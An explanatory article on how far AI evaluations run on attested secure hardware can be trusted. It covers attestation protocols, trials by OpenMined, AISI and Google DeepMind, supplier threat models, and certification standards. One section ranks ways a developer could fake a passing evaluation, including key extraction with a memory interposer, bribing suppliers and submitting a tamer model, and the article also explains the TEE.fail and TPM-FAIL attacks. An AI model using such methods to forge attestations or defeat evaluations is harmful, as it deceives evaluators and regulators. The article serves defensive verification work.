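# Supply-chain trust in AI evaluation hardware: manufacturing, firmware updates and key provisioning

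## What evaluation hardware proves and whom it asks you to trust

Evaluation hardware consists of the processors, servers and security chips that run an AI evaluation and sign its result. The signature lets an outsider check which model ran, which tests it was given, and what it scored. But the signature is only as trustworthy as the work of the people who designed the chip, manufactured it, wrote the low-level software that starts it, and installed the secret key it signs with. Supply-chain trust is how far an outsider can rely on that work, nearly all of which the evaluator does not see.

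These evaluations involve four roles. The evaluator runs the tests, and the developer owns the model. The operator physically controls the machines, usually in a data centre. The vendor designs the chips and certifies their keys. One company can hold several of these roles, as Amazon and Google do in the trials below.

The hardware addresses a conflict in which neither the developer nor the evaluator wants to hand over what it holds. A developer guards its model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone with a copy of them has the product. An evaluator guards its test set because a developer that has the questions can train on them, on purpose or by accident, and the score then measures memory. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, a Google DeepMind announcement, compare this to a student who has glimpsed the exam paper.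 In practice, the evaluator usually sends its prompts through the developer's interface and relies on a contract that forbids anyone to keep them. Developers rarely hand over the weights instead. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no outside evaluator who has received unencrypted frontier weights to protect a benchmark.

A regulator, a customer or a rival state may also want proof of the result without seeing the weights or the questions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, lists verifying evaluation results among the things states would have to be able to do before they could hold each other to rules on large-scale AI. One example it gives is a rule that frontier models must be tested for how much they increase access to weapons of mass destruction.

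One answer is a host that everyone trusts. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme in July 2026 that fills this role for parties who trust it. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, data owners and model developers submit their data and models to a closed testing environment, and NIST returns the scores. Another answer is a zero-knowledge proof, which can show that a given model produced a given output and reveal nothing else, but *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) puts the slowdown at several orders of magnitude. Evaluation hardware can run at near normal speed, but it requires the parties to trust a chip and the companies behind it instead of a neutral host.

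### From a hash to an attestation

A hash is a short number that a public procedure computes from a file of any size. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A developer can therefore publish the hash of its weights while keeping the weights secret, and anyone who later gets the same hash from a loaded model knows that the file is the same. But if the software computes the hash too early in loading, such as before it compresses the weights, the hash won't reflect later changes. Gloria Z points out that two models with quite different properties could then share a hash without anyone breaking the hash function.

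A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that this private key signed exactly this message. The check does not show who holds the private key. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular owner. A hardware vendor signs a device certificate to attest that a public key belongs to a genuine chip. The vendor's signing key may have its own certificate, signed with a higher key. This certificate chain ends in a root key that the vendor publishes and the checker accepts without further proof.

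Firmware is the low-level software that starts and controls a chip, and the vendor can usually update it. A server starts up in stages. Code in read-only memory runs first and loads the firmware, which sets up the memory and loads a bootloader. The bootloader then loads the operating system, which starts the application. Each stage can check the next before handing over control, but nothing checks the first. The code in read-only memory, together with a secret in the silicon, is called the root of trust.

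A trusted execution environment (TEE), or secure enclave, is an isolated part of a processor that keeps out even the operator, who can normally read anything in the machine's memory. The chip usually encrypts whatever the TEE writes to memory, using a key that it generates anew at each start and that no software can read. Early designs such as Intel's SGX protected a single program. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine, which can hold an operating system and a model. NVIDIA's H100 was the first graphics processor (GPU, the kind of chip that runs most large models) with a similar mode. Both parties need to know what software is inside a TEE, because the TEE stops others from looking in but doesn't stop that software from sending data out.

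They learn it from a measurement, which is a hash of the code or configuration on a device. During start-up the chip folds each stage into a register that software can add to but not overwrite. In the usual scheme the rule is

new value = HASH(old value ‖ HASH(next stage)),

where ‖ joins two numbers end to end. The final value depends on every stage and on their order, so malicious code that loads late cannot erase the trace of its own loading. Whoever checks the value compares it with a reference value, the measurement that approved software should produce. This is informative only if people can rebuild the software from public source and get an identical file. Otherwise, as Trask and colleagues observe, they can tell that the machine runs some fixed software but not which.

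Attackers can get in through anything the measurement doesn't cover. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, reports 28 issues in one large TEE system. Eight were high-severity and could have let attackers bypass the system's privacy guarantees.

An attestation is a signed report of a device's measurements that a remote party can check. It also contains details of the firmware and a small field that the software inside can fill with its own data. The device signs the report with its attestation key, and the certificate chain links the public half of that key to the vendor. The verifier is the party or software that decides whether to accept the report. If the signature and certificates are valid and the measurements match the expected values, the verifier concludes that a genuine chip with known firmware has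 loaded known software. The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware and software whose failure would invalidate this conclusion.

### The Attestable Audits protocol

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, assembled these parts into a protocol for AI benchmarks. Its central run goes as follows.

1. A fresh TEE starts from a public software image. The software inside generates a new pair of keys, *pk* (public) and *sk* (private).
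2. The TEE publishes an attestation *A* = ({*pk*}, *PCR*, *σ*). It contains the new public key, the measurements *PCR* of the firmware and the software image, and a signature *σ* over both.
3. The developer and the evaluator each check *A*. Each then uses *pk* to create a one-off encryption key together with a sealed copy of it that only *sk* can open. The developer encrypts the model *M* this way, the evaluator encrypts its test code *AC* and test data *AD*, and both send the results to the TEE.
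4. The TEE decrypts everything and runs the tests in a sandbox, a closed-off area from which neither the model's code nor the test code can tamper with the rest of the system.
5. The tests yield a single aggregate result *R*. The TEE hashes the model and the tests and signs a second attestation, which binds those hashes to *R*.
6. The TEE publishes the result and the attestation to a transparency log, a public record that makes later alterations visible, and shuts down.

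Most of the protection comes from attesting to a fresh public key, *pk*. Without that attestation, the operator could give the developer its own public key, obtain the weights, and pass them on to a genuine TEE undetected. Because the signed report includes *pk*, a developer that encrypts the weights to *pk* knows that only the measured software can decrypt them.

The second attestation has a small flaw as printed. Schnabl and colleagues describe it as binding the result to the hashes, but their pseudocode signs only the two hashes and publishes *R* alongside them. If an engineer implemented the pseudocode literally, someone could change the score and the signature would still be valid. Adding *R* to the signed data would easily fix this. Schnabl and colleagues also leave out replay prevention and key rotation, but they acknowledge that a real system needs both.

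A second protocol can be used before the audit. A developer has a TEE compress a large model into a smaller one and sign the hashes of both, which lets outsiders verify where the smaller model came from, but not that the two behave alike. In a third protocol, used after the audit, a TEE serves the model to the public. It loads the weights, stops if their hash differs from the one in the log, and signs every answer together with the prompt, the model's hash and the audit result. Users can then confirm that the answer came from the audited model.

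The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE, which had no GPU. The model's weights were compressed to 4 bits each to fit in memory. The team ran 500 prompts on each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions), XSum (summaries of news articles) and ToxicChat (user messages, some of which try to provoke toxic replies). It compared the TEE with two ordinary machines and with a GPU running the uncompressed model. A token in the table is a word or part of a word.

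| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy | Toxic replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| Ordinary machine, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| Ordinary machine, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% | 1.7% |
| GPU, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

The TEE cost about twice as much per token as ordinary processors. Most of the extra cost comes from renting a machine twice as large, because the host system needs its own cores. Encryption adds little, since the TEE was only about a tenth slower on the same number of cores. The TEE cost about 48 times as much as the GPU ($5.80 against $0.12). The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times is the ratio for ordinary processors, which cost $2.61. Processing 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours in the TEE and eight minutes on the GPU.

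The scores show little more than that benchmarks run sensibly inside a TEE. With 500 prompts, toxicity rates of 2.4% and 2.6% differ by only one reply (12 versus 13). Schnabl and colleagues attribute the larger difference in MMLU accuracy to the compressed weights and a shorter context, which are due to limited memory rather than attestation.

Newer hardware has removed much of the overhead. In *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, NVIDIA claims that confidential computing on its Blackwell GPUs runs at up to 98% of normal speed, with up to eight GPUs working together. That is a vendor's best-case figure for its own product, but even a much worse result would make the prototype's overhead figures out of date.

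Schnabl and colleagues state that every party still has to trust the vendor of the TEE. In their prototype the vendor is AWS, which also operates the machines, so AWS supplies the TEE that is meant to protect users from AWS. Running the same audit on several vendors' hardware would reduce this dependence but weaken secrecy somewhat.

### Trials between organisations

In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for computing on data its users cannot see, ran a pilot with Anthropic and staff of the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI, now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the pilot used GPT-2, an old open model, in place of Anthropic's private ones, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of AISI's confidential tests. The TEE was a container on Microsoft's Azure cloud that combined AMD SEV-SNP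 with an NVIDIA H100, and Microsoft's and NVIDIA's own services checked the attestations.

Each organisation kept its asset on its own server next to a mock version in the same format. A researcher wrote the evaluation code against the mock versions, and both organisations reviewed and approved it. The TEE then fetched the originals, ran the code, returned the result to the researcher and shut down. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds on a joint call. Transferring the assets, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest reading and agreeing. According to the pilot's report, the aim was to test this process of agreement, not the attestation. No secrets were at stake, so the pilot is weak evidence of how well the hardware would resist someone trying to steal one.

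In two evaluations in 2026, both the model and the test prompts were private. Google DeepMind supplied a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested it with prompts that no model had processed before, taken from the reserve set of AILuminate, a hazard benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. AVERI's test ran on a Google Cloud machine with Intel TDX and one NVIDIA H100. The Singapore AI Safety Institute used private prompts designed to elicit content harmful in Singapore's context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses.

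*Double Blind Evals*, the technical report on these tests, demonstrates a method but gives no scores, so readers learn nothing about the model from it. It discloses three gaps in verification. AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all the code that ran next to its prompts, because rewriting Gemini's software to use only open-source components was too much work for the project. Outsiders cannot reproduce the individual builds of the TEE's operating system. Google's services both signed and verified the attestation report. Trask and colleagues say a TEE is valuable because a cloud provider and a chip manufacturer would have to collude to defeat it. In this test Google owned the model, ran the cloud and took part in verification, so it seems that a false report from Google alone might have been enough to defeat the TEE.

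The participants themselves call Flash Lite "frontier-class"; it is the light version of its model family. As of October 2026, no developer appears to have published a test of its current flagship model on attested hardware, though a developer may have run one without announcing it. Government interest is growing. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces joint research between OpenMined and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation on evaluations that keep models and data confidential.

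### Where the protocol rests on a supplier

In Attestable Audits, the developer relies on a signature and some numbers when it checks *A* and decides to release its weights. Whether it can trust the signature and numbers depends on the circuit, the firmware and the attestation key. Baker and colleagues expect checks built into AI chips to give the clearest view of what the chips are doing, but they cite untrusted suppliers as an example of the severe security challenges these checks face.

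From the moment the TEE starts, the protocol assumes that the chip isolates the TEE's memory, generates unpredictable keys and reports the hash it actually computed. A chip with a hidden alteration could leak *sk* to the operator, or report the approved measurement whatever software it had loaded, and *A* would look the same. The protocol could not detect this, because each of its checks examines something the chip produced. Gloria Z considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem for TEEs in AI governance. Chip design, supply chains and manufacturing are all opaque to users, and if an inspector is let into the factory, users have to trust the inspector instead.

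*PCR* covers firmware, but a measurement identifies firmware without revealing what it does. For the lowest layers (the processor's microcode and the firmware of its security processor), vendors publish no source code that anyone could rebuild. This firmware also helps produce the report that the verifier reads. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask and colleagues accept this because the same vendor's key signs the attestation anyway, a verifier can refuse versions below a chosen minimum, and every customer runs the same firmware, so an operator cannot use it to target one victim. Their argument seems right for operators, but it is much weaker for the vendor or for someone who can make the vendor sign a special build. Firmware that all customers share also exposes all of them to the same flaw.

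Trust in *σ* depends on the attestation key. NVIDIA says it fuses a private signing key into each GPU during manufacture and never exposes it to software, firmware or the host system. A verifier cannot observe any of that. It sees a public key and a certificate chain, and a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from the chip or from a thief. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) raises this limit about a new scheme for releasing weights only to attested machines. The damage depends on which key is compromised. A person who extracts one chip's key can forge reports in that chip's name, while a person who controls the vendor's certifying key can certify any number of fake chips as genuine. Neither needs to possess a chip to sign whatever measurements they choose, as Gloria Z notes. In Attestable Audits, such a forger could put a result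 that no machine had computed in the public log, with correct hashes and a valid certificate chain. The forger could also present their own *pk* at the start and receive both the weights and the test set in readable form.

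## Deciding which attackers and which stages to guard against

A threat model is a written statement of who might attack a system, what they want, what they can reach, and which attacks the design leaves undefended. An evaluator needs one before choosing hardware, because a defence against one attacker is often useless against another. A locked cage keeps a technician away from a server, but it doesn't stop someone who copied the server's key at the factory.

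Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a pattern to copy. He describes a circuit that would stop AI chips from working without a current licence. He states what he wants to prevent, which is unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips. His attackers are a clandestine non-state project with about $1 billion and, in the harder case, a state that may have helped design and make the chips. He then lists the attacks, with countermeasures for each.

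### Harms and attackers

An attack on an evaluation can do three kinds of harm: the device signs a false result, the hidden tests leak, or the weights leak.

Which harm matters most depends on who runs the machines. If the developer hosts the evaluation, it already has the weights, and the evaluator risks false results and leaked tests. If the evaluator hosts it, the developer risks theft of the weights. *Attestable Audit* (2026), a different work from the *Attestable Audits* protocol above, recommends a neutral host for this reason.

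The attackers differ mainly in what they can reach:

- **A dishonest operator** has full control of the host software and can open the case. This may be the developer under test.
- **An intruder or insider at a supplier** can alter a design, sign firmware or copy keys, but has to hide it from colleagues. *CIPHR* (2026), a paper on concealing chip designs, assumes that an attacker may control any company from design to distribution. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) considers a narrower case, in which the factories that make and test the chip are untrusted, as are some users after delivery.
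- **A state with influence over a vendor** can give orders and doesn't need to sneak in. It may also be able to enlist several companies at once.

A state attacker is a realistic worry because so few companies make AI chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) points to Nvidia in design, TSMC in fabrication and ASML in manufacturing equipment, and notes that the companies in this chain are mostly in countries allied with the United States. A rival of the United States would have to trust them all. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that an attestation protocol cannot stop a manufacturer and a spy agency from jointly producing valid attestations for a fake TEE. They might still be unable to read a genuine TEE that is already running, but that would not protect an evaluator, whose tests would go to the fake one.

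### The stages of a device's life

The table below follows a device from design to repair. In the last column, "field" means someone has carried out such an attack in practice, "laboratory" means researchers have demonstrated it, and "argued" means the possibility is supported only by reasoning. The evidence covers computing equipment in general.

| Stage | What an attacker could alter | Who could do it | Devices affected by one success | Can a patch repair it? | Evidence |
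|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Circuit, random-number generator, code in read-only memory | Vendor's engineers, outside suppliers of circuit blocks | Every chip of that model | Rarely | Argued |
| Fabrication | Circuit, through a hardware Trojan (a hidden malicious change) | Chip factory staff, a state behind them | A production run | No | Laboratory, on test chips |
| Packaging and test | The chip inside the package, or its claimed identity | Packaging and test contractors | One chip to a production run | No | Field for counterfeits, otherwise argued |
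| Board assembly | Added or swapped parts, stored firmware | Server maker's staff and contractors | One board to a batch | Firmware often, parts no | Laboratory, on other equipment |
| Shipping | The same, on a finished server | Carriers, intelligence services | One server to a shipment | Firmware often, parts no | Field, on network routers |
| Key provisioning | Copied private keys, certificates for fake chips | Vendor's staff, an intruder, a state | One chip for a device key, a product line for a certifying key | No, the vendor must revoke | Argued for theft at the vendor |
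| Updates | Firmware carrying the vendor's signature, or a return to a flawed version | Vendor's staff, a thief with the signing key, the operator | One machine to all that install it | Usually, but not keys already taken | Field on PCs, laboratory on AMD servers |
| Repair and daily operation | Memory connections, replacement parts, supply voltage | Operator's technicians, repair contractors | One machine | Often no | Laboratory |

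Two of the field entries come from well-known cases. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed US intelligence staff opening routers in transit, and Kaspersky reported in 2019 that attackers had spread malware through ASUS's update tool.

Attacks at the early stages reach the most devices and are the hardest to repair, but no public case seems to involve an AI chip. The best evidence against current TEEs is an attack from the end of the table, TEE.fail, which researchers disclosed in 2025. It uses an interposer, a device that sits between a memory module and its slot and records the traffic. The processor encrypts that traffic, but until the key changes, the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. An observer can therefore recognise repeated values and use them to work out secrets, including attestation keys. *Attestable Audit* puts the cost of the equipment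 at under $1,000.

A repair would require changing the encryption circuit inside the processor, according to *TEE Anchor* (2026). The trade outlet SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD intends to issue mitigations, and that the stolen keys could also undermine NVIDIA's confidential computing on GPUs.

Some attacks don't require opening the case. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used only software to extract the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan server processors derive their attestation keys. They combined a flaw in how the chip decrypts its firmware with weak access controls on the fuses where it stores permanent secrets. AMD's patch blocks this extraction, but the attestation keys for all firmware versions come from the same secret, so anyone who extracted it before the patch can still forge a report that the chip is running the newest version.

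The number of devices affected matters less for an evaluation than it does elsewhere, because a developer that wants a false pass needs only one key from one chip. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) finds it somewhat reassuring that physical attacks do not scale, since even a state could not afford to probe or edit thousands of chips one by one. He considers a backdoor that spreads through a production run the more serious threat from states. This is convincing for rules on AI training, where a cheat needs thousands of chips, but less so for evaluations.

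### What commercial products assume

Vendors built confidential computing for cloud customers who don't want the cloud company to read their data. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) sets out the resulting assumptions for AMD's version.

They list as untrusted the hypervisor (the software that divides a server among virtual machines), the host operating system, the management software, other customers, the network and the storage. They also list employees with full administrative access and technicians who handle machines that are switched off.

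The list of what the customer trusts is shorter, but it rests on stronger assumptions. The customer trusts that AMD put no backdoor in the silicon, keeps its root keys safe, distributes authentic certificates and wrote security firmware without exploitable flaws. The customer also trusts the standard cryptography and the program running inside the TEE, and trusts whoever physically hosts the machine not to attack it with specialised equipment. In most clouds one company runs the hypervisor and houses the hardware, so the customer trusts that company not to tamper with the hardware even though it does not trust the company's software.

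*Kettle* (2026), a system for proving which source code a program came from, sets the same limits on which attacks it covers. It trusts the hardware vendor, treats the operator's software access as a threat, and excludes attacks that use memory interposers.

Asad and colleagues say that attacks such as TEE.fail confirm the decision to leave physical attacks outside the threat model. That decision is reasonable for a cloud customer, because a cloud company would risk a great deal for little gain by soldering a probe onto a customer's server. It doesn't work when the developer hosts its own evaluation, because the party assumed not to touch the hardware then has the strongest motive to do so. The threat model for an adversarial evaluation therefore has to include physical attacks, side channels (leaks through timing, power use or memory access patterns) and dishonesty at the vendor. It can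 usually leave out availability, which SEV-SNP doesn't guarantee either, because an operator that switches the machine off doesn't pass the evaluation.

Baker and colleagues list six reasons to doubt the security features of AI chips. They were considering treaties, under which a verifier would have to oversee thousands of chips in other countries. An evaluation uses far fewer machines, which makes some of these problems much smaller. The last column gives a judgement of how much that difference helps with each one.

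| Challenge | Evidence from Baker and colleagues | Weight for an evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed track record | A graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020. Intel counted 55 flaws in 2024 across its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technology. iPhones, by contrast, have become much harder to break. | Full |
| Weak security practices | Chip companies rarely hire leading outside laboratories to attack their products, and bounties rarely exceed $100,000. NVIDIA's GPUs lack a region reserved for security functions. | Full |
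| Performance against security | Vendors have commercial reasons to favour speed and early release. | Smaller, since a test can run slowly |
| Untrusted supply chains | A verifier may distrust both designer and manufacturer, above all between the United States and China. | Depends on the parties |
| Untrusted surroundings | The party under test may control the building and the network. | Severe if the developer hosts |
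| Little room for repair | Replacing 4 million H100 GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. | Much smaller, since few machines need replacing |

Intel's count of 55 includes flaws that its own staff found, so it partly reflects how hard people looked for them. Still, some flaws have broken TEEs within their own threat model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* cites the ÆPIC Leak, a processor flaw that let an attacker with only software access steal secrets from running programs and forge attestations.

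### Whether auditing the hardware is the biggest gap

Gloria Z sorts the problems by what it would take to solve them. Software bugs and outdated firmware have known remedies. Open chip designs and reproducible software need money and willingness. No settled design exists for proving that a data centre has declared all its computing, or for removing the need to trust the few vendors that create and certify chip keys.

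She seems right that hardware auditability is the biggest problem for a treaty, where the adversary is a state that may have had the chips in advance, has leverage over vendors and runs a large intelligence service. In the commercial case, the adversary is a service provider who wants to cut corners. An evaluation between cooperating companies is closer to the commercial case. It also avoids one of her unsolved problems, accounting for all of the developer's computing, because trusting a single test doesn't require that.

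Ansari reaches a similar conclusion from the defender's side. He argues that protection can be imperfect, but it should make cheating cost more than compliance for companies and other non-state groups, and it should leave detectable evidence when a state cheats, as nuclear inspections aim to do.

Ansari expects companies to attack mostly through software and firmware, and reserves physical attacks for richer opponents, but any company can afford a physical attack that uses an interposer costing less than $1,000. If a failed test would delay a product by months, cheating costs far less than complying. For cooperating companies, a defence against Trojans is probably unnecessary, but control of the machine is essential unless so little depends on the result that nobody would bother to fake it.

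### A developer that wants a false pass

Suppose a developer hosts an evaluation in its own data centre and wants to pass a test that its model would fail. The evaluator sends encrypted tests over the network and accepts any result with a valid attestation. The developer's options are ordered here roughly from cheapest to most expensive. This order is a judgement, because only the interposer has a published price.

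1. **Submit a tamer model.** The developer has one model tested and sells another. This costs little, requires no attack on the hardware and produces a genuine signature. The signed hash identifies the tested weights, so the risk is high if someone checks the hash of the model on sale and close to nil if nobody does.
2. **Exploit careless checking.** The developer looks for a setting that the measurement omits, or for a verifier that accepts outdated firmware. Gloria Z says she would start with this kind of complacency if she were the attacker. It might take a few engineers some weeks. An outside code audit could expose it, but the developer could call it a bug.
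3. **Take a key from an older chip by software.** An affected AMD Milan server and considerable expertise would be enough. The attack needs no probe on the machine, but the attestation discloses the processor family, so an evaluator can refuse the whole family.
4. **Take a key with an interposer.** This needs cheap equipment, skilled staff and a server, and it works on current firmware. The developer can do it on a second server in a private workshop, where the data centre's cameras see nothing, and then sign as that server. The main risk is that a member of staff talks.
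5. **Recruit someone at a supplier.** A bribe could buy a certificate for a fake chip or a signature on altered firmware. The price is unknown, an outsider learns the secret, and discovery could cost the developer its source of chips.
6. **Plant a Trojan.** This takes years of preparation and help from inside the design or manufacturing chain. For a single false pass it makes no sense while the interposer works.

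An evaluator facing this developer should therefore begin with the hash of the deployed model and strict verification, and then decide which machines to accept. AMD's standard attestations include each chip's identifier, so the evaluator can register particular chips and reject the rest. Registration doesn't help if the developer has already extracted the server's key. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to supply the server, or get it from a source the developer could not reach, and keep it under seal or guard.

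Moving the evaluation elsewhere may be simpler. *Attestable Audit* favours a cloud company as host because its data centres are guarded and often in undisclosed locations, but only if the company has no reason to side with either party. Google would not have met that condition in the 2026 trial of its own model.

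## Choosing hardware: what standards, certificates and open designs assure

Keeping a server under seal protects an evaluation only if the server was sound when it arrived. A buyer can't see inside a chip, so vendors offer certificates, audit reports and sometimes the design itself. These documents cover different things, and a buyer can easily assume that a certificate for one part of a chip covers the whole chip.

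| Assurance | What it examines | Who examines it | What it leaves out | Current version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIPS 140-3 | One cryptographic module, at stated hardware and firmware versions | An accredited laboratory, then the US and Canadian governments | Everything outside the module's boundary, and hidden changes made at the factory | Approved 2019, the only version open to new modules |
| Common Criteria | A product against a stated target, sometimes with its production site | A licensed laboratory, then a national certification body | Any threat the target doesn't name | CC:2022 (ISO/IEC 15408:2022) |
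| ISO/IEC 20243 | A supplier's practices against tampering and counterfeits | The supplier itself or an outside assessor | The chip in hand | 2023 edition |
| NIST SP 800-161 | How an organisation manages the risks its suppliers bring | Nobody, since it is guidance | Proof that anyone followed it | Revision 1 (2022), updated November 2024 |
| OCP S.A.F.E. | Firmware and, in the widest scope, resistance to physical attack | An approved private laboratory | Whatever the chosen scope excludes | Framework revision 1.1, October 2024 |

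### Certificates for modules and products

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the sets of hardware, software and firmware that encrypt or sign data or store keys inside a defined boundary. According to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, an independent laboratory tests each module against fixed requirements, and NIST and its Canadian partner review the laboratory's report. US federal agencies must use validated modules wherever they require cryptography. NIST treats data protected by any other module as unencrypted, so a government evaluator may have to use a certified one.

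The standard has four security levels. A Level 2 module must show visible evidence of tampering. Level 3 adds a requirement to detect certain kinds of tampering and respond, for example by erasing the module's keys. A developer that hosts its own evaluation could open a Level 2 device, take the key and never show anyone the damage.

The boundary of a validated module matters as much as its security level. Thales TCT's *FIPS 140 Certifications* gives the example of a server whose validated module is a single card inside it. A vendor can therefore truthfully advertise validated cryptography even when the circuit that signs attestations is outside the module. The memory connections that TEE.fail tapped would also normally be outside a processor's cryptographic module.

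Certificates also expire. A FIPS 140-3 validation lasts five years, or two if NIST issued it under an interim scheme meant to shorten the queue. The remaining certificates under the older FIPS 140-2 moved to a historical list after 21 September 2026. NIST still supports buying those modules for existing systems, and has warned that the choice of FIPS 140-3 modules might stay limited for several years. A historical certificate doesn't mean anyone has broken the module. A firmware patch can cause more trouble, because the laboratory didn't test the repaired version. Until the vendor has that version validated, the buyer must either keep the unpatched firmware or run firmware that isn't certified.

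FIPS fixes the requirements in advance, whereas Common Criteria lets the vendor state them in a security target, which lists the product's protective functions, the threats they address and the assumptions they rest on. A laboratory then checks the product against the target. Governments and industry groups also publish protection profiles, ready-made requirements for one class of product that leave the vendor less room to choose. The evaluation assurance level (EAL), from 1 to 7, indicates how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, not how secure the product is, so a high level against a narrow target may be worth less than a lower level against a broad one. If the target assumes that the operator is honest, the certificate doesn't cover cheating by a developer that runs its own test.

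A Common Criteria evaluation of a security chip often includes visits to the sites where people design the chip, manufacture it and load keys into it. Assessors check who can enter, how staff handle design files and what happens to rejected chips. Nothing else in the table requires someone independent of the vendor to visit the factory. But an assessor who visits for a few days can check only the procedures, not the circuit on every chip that ships.

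### Standards for the supplier

ISO/IEC 20243 began as a standard of The Open Group, an industry consortium. It sets out what a technology company should do to keep malicious parts and counterfeits out of its products, from secure development to choosing suppliers. A company can assess itself or pay an outside assessor, so a buyer should ask which it did. The outside assessor takes a sample of products and examines evidence that the company followed its procedures for them.

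NIST SP 800-161 is mainly guidance for buyers on ranking suppliers by importance, writing security terms into contracts and planning for a supplier's failure. It has no certificate, so a vendor's claim to be "compliant" means little unless the vendor shows which practices it adopted. Evaluators can best use the document as a source of contract terms, such as a duty to report a stolen signing key within a fixed time.

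Both standards reduce carelessness, but a company that satisfies every clause could still employ a disloyal engineer or take orders from a state.

### Outside reviews of firmware

The Open Compute Project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023), or S.A.F.E., comes from an industry group that shares designs for data-centre equipment. It sends a vendor's firmware to an approved outside laboratory. Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025), in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, describe the process from the laboratory's side. The vendor hands over internal documents, circuit diagrams and access to its experts. The laboratory first writes or checks a threat model, and then reviews the device in up to three scopes, each building on the last:

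1. Scope 1 looks for flaws that would compromise a single component, usually by reading its firmware source code.
2. Scope 2 examines how components interact and where one trusts another without good reason.
3. Scope 3 covers physical attacks, including faults induced in a running chip and leaks through power use or timing.

The later scopes matter for a TEE. In one Scope 2 review, Kondziela and colleagues found unclear trust boundaries between a device's main system and its new TEE, which would have let one exploit the other. In another job, they physically disturbed a device's main chip to try to make it skip its firmware checks, and quickly showed that such attacks were plausible. IOActive (2026), another approved reviewer, says that Scope 3 should ideally include a review of the RTL, the code from which engineers generate the chip's circuits, which suggests that some physical reviews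 go ahead without it.

A S.A.F.E. review has no pass or fail result. The laboratory gives the vendor a confidential report, the vendor fixes what it chooses, and the laboratory tests again. The public sees only a short-form report, and only if the vendor asks for one. To claim the programme's endorsement, the vendor must publish this report, even if it lists unresolved flaws. A vendor that dislikes the findings can leave them unpublished, so a missing report could mean that there was no review or that it went badly. The laboratory can also refuse to issue the short-form report if the vendor withheld too much.

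This process did not specify which security features a device should have. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* reports that the Open Compute Project filled this gap in January 2026 with S.O.L.I.D. version 1.0, a set of requirements for specific kinds of device. NIST SP 800-193 gives similar guidelines for firmware alone, under which a device should protect its firmware, detect corruption and recover from it.

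### What certification missed in TPM-FAIL

A trusted platform module (TPM) stores a computer's keys and security measurements, and signs attestations with keys that should never leave it. *TPM-FAIL* (Moghimi et al., 2020) measured how long several TPMs took to produce signatures, working from the outside without source code. The timings leaked information about the signing keys in two of them, a TPM that Intel implemented in firmware and a separate STMicroelectronics chip with a Common Criteria certificate at EAL4+.

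The leak came from a random number that the signer needs for each signature. In ECDSA, a common signature scheme, let *d* be the private key, *h* the hash of the message, *n* a fixed public number and *k* the fresh random number. The signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*, where *r* is computed from *k* and

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *n*, so that *k* = *s*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *n*.

Everyone can see *h*, *r* and *s*, so anyone who learned a single *k* could solve for *d*. The TPMs finished sooner when *k* began with several zeros, so an observer could tell from the timing which signatures used an unusually small *k*. Each of these signatures narrows down *d* slightly, because only some values of *d* would make *k* that small. With enough of them, a lattice algorithm (a method for finding small solutions to many equations at once) recovers the one *d* that fits them all.

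Recovering the key from the Intel TPM took about 1,300 signatures and less than two minutes. One random number in 16 starts with four zero bits, so about 80 of those signatures would be useful. Recovering the STMicroelectronics chip's key took fewer than 40,000 signatures. The team also recovered a server's key over a network, without an account on the machine, by timing about 45,000 connections.

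Intel issued new firmware in November 2019. STMicroelectronics prepared a corrected version, which the researchers tested and found to resist the attack. A certificate applies to one version, so a corrected product needs its own assessment. No certification body seems to have explained publicly how the leak went undetected. In 2017, researchers had already disclosed ROCA, a flaw that made some certified Infineon chips generate guessable keys.

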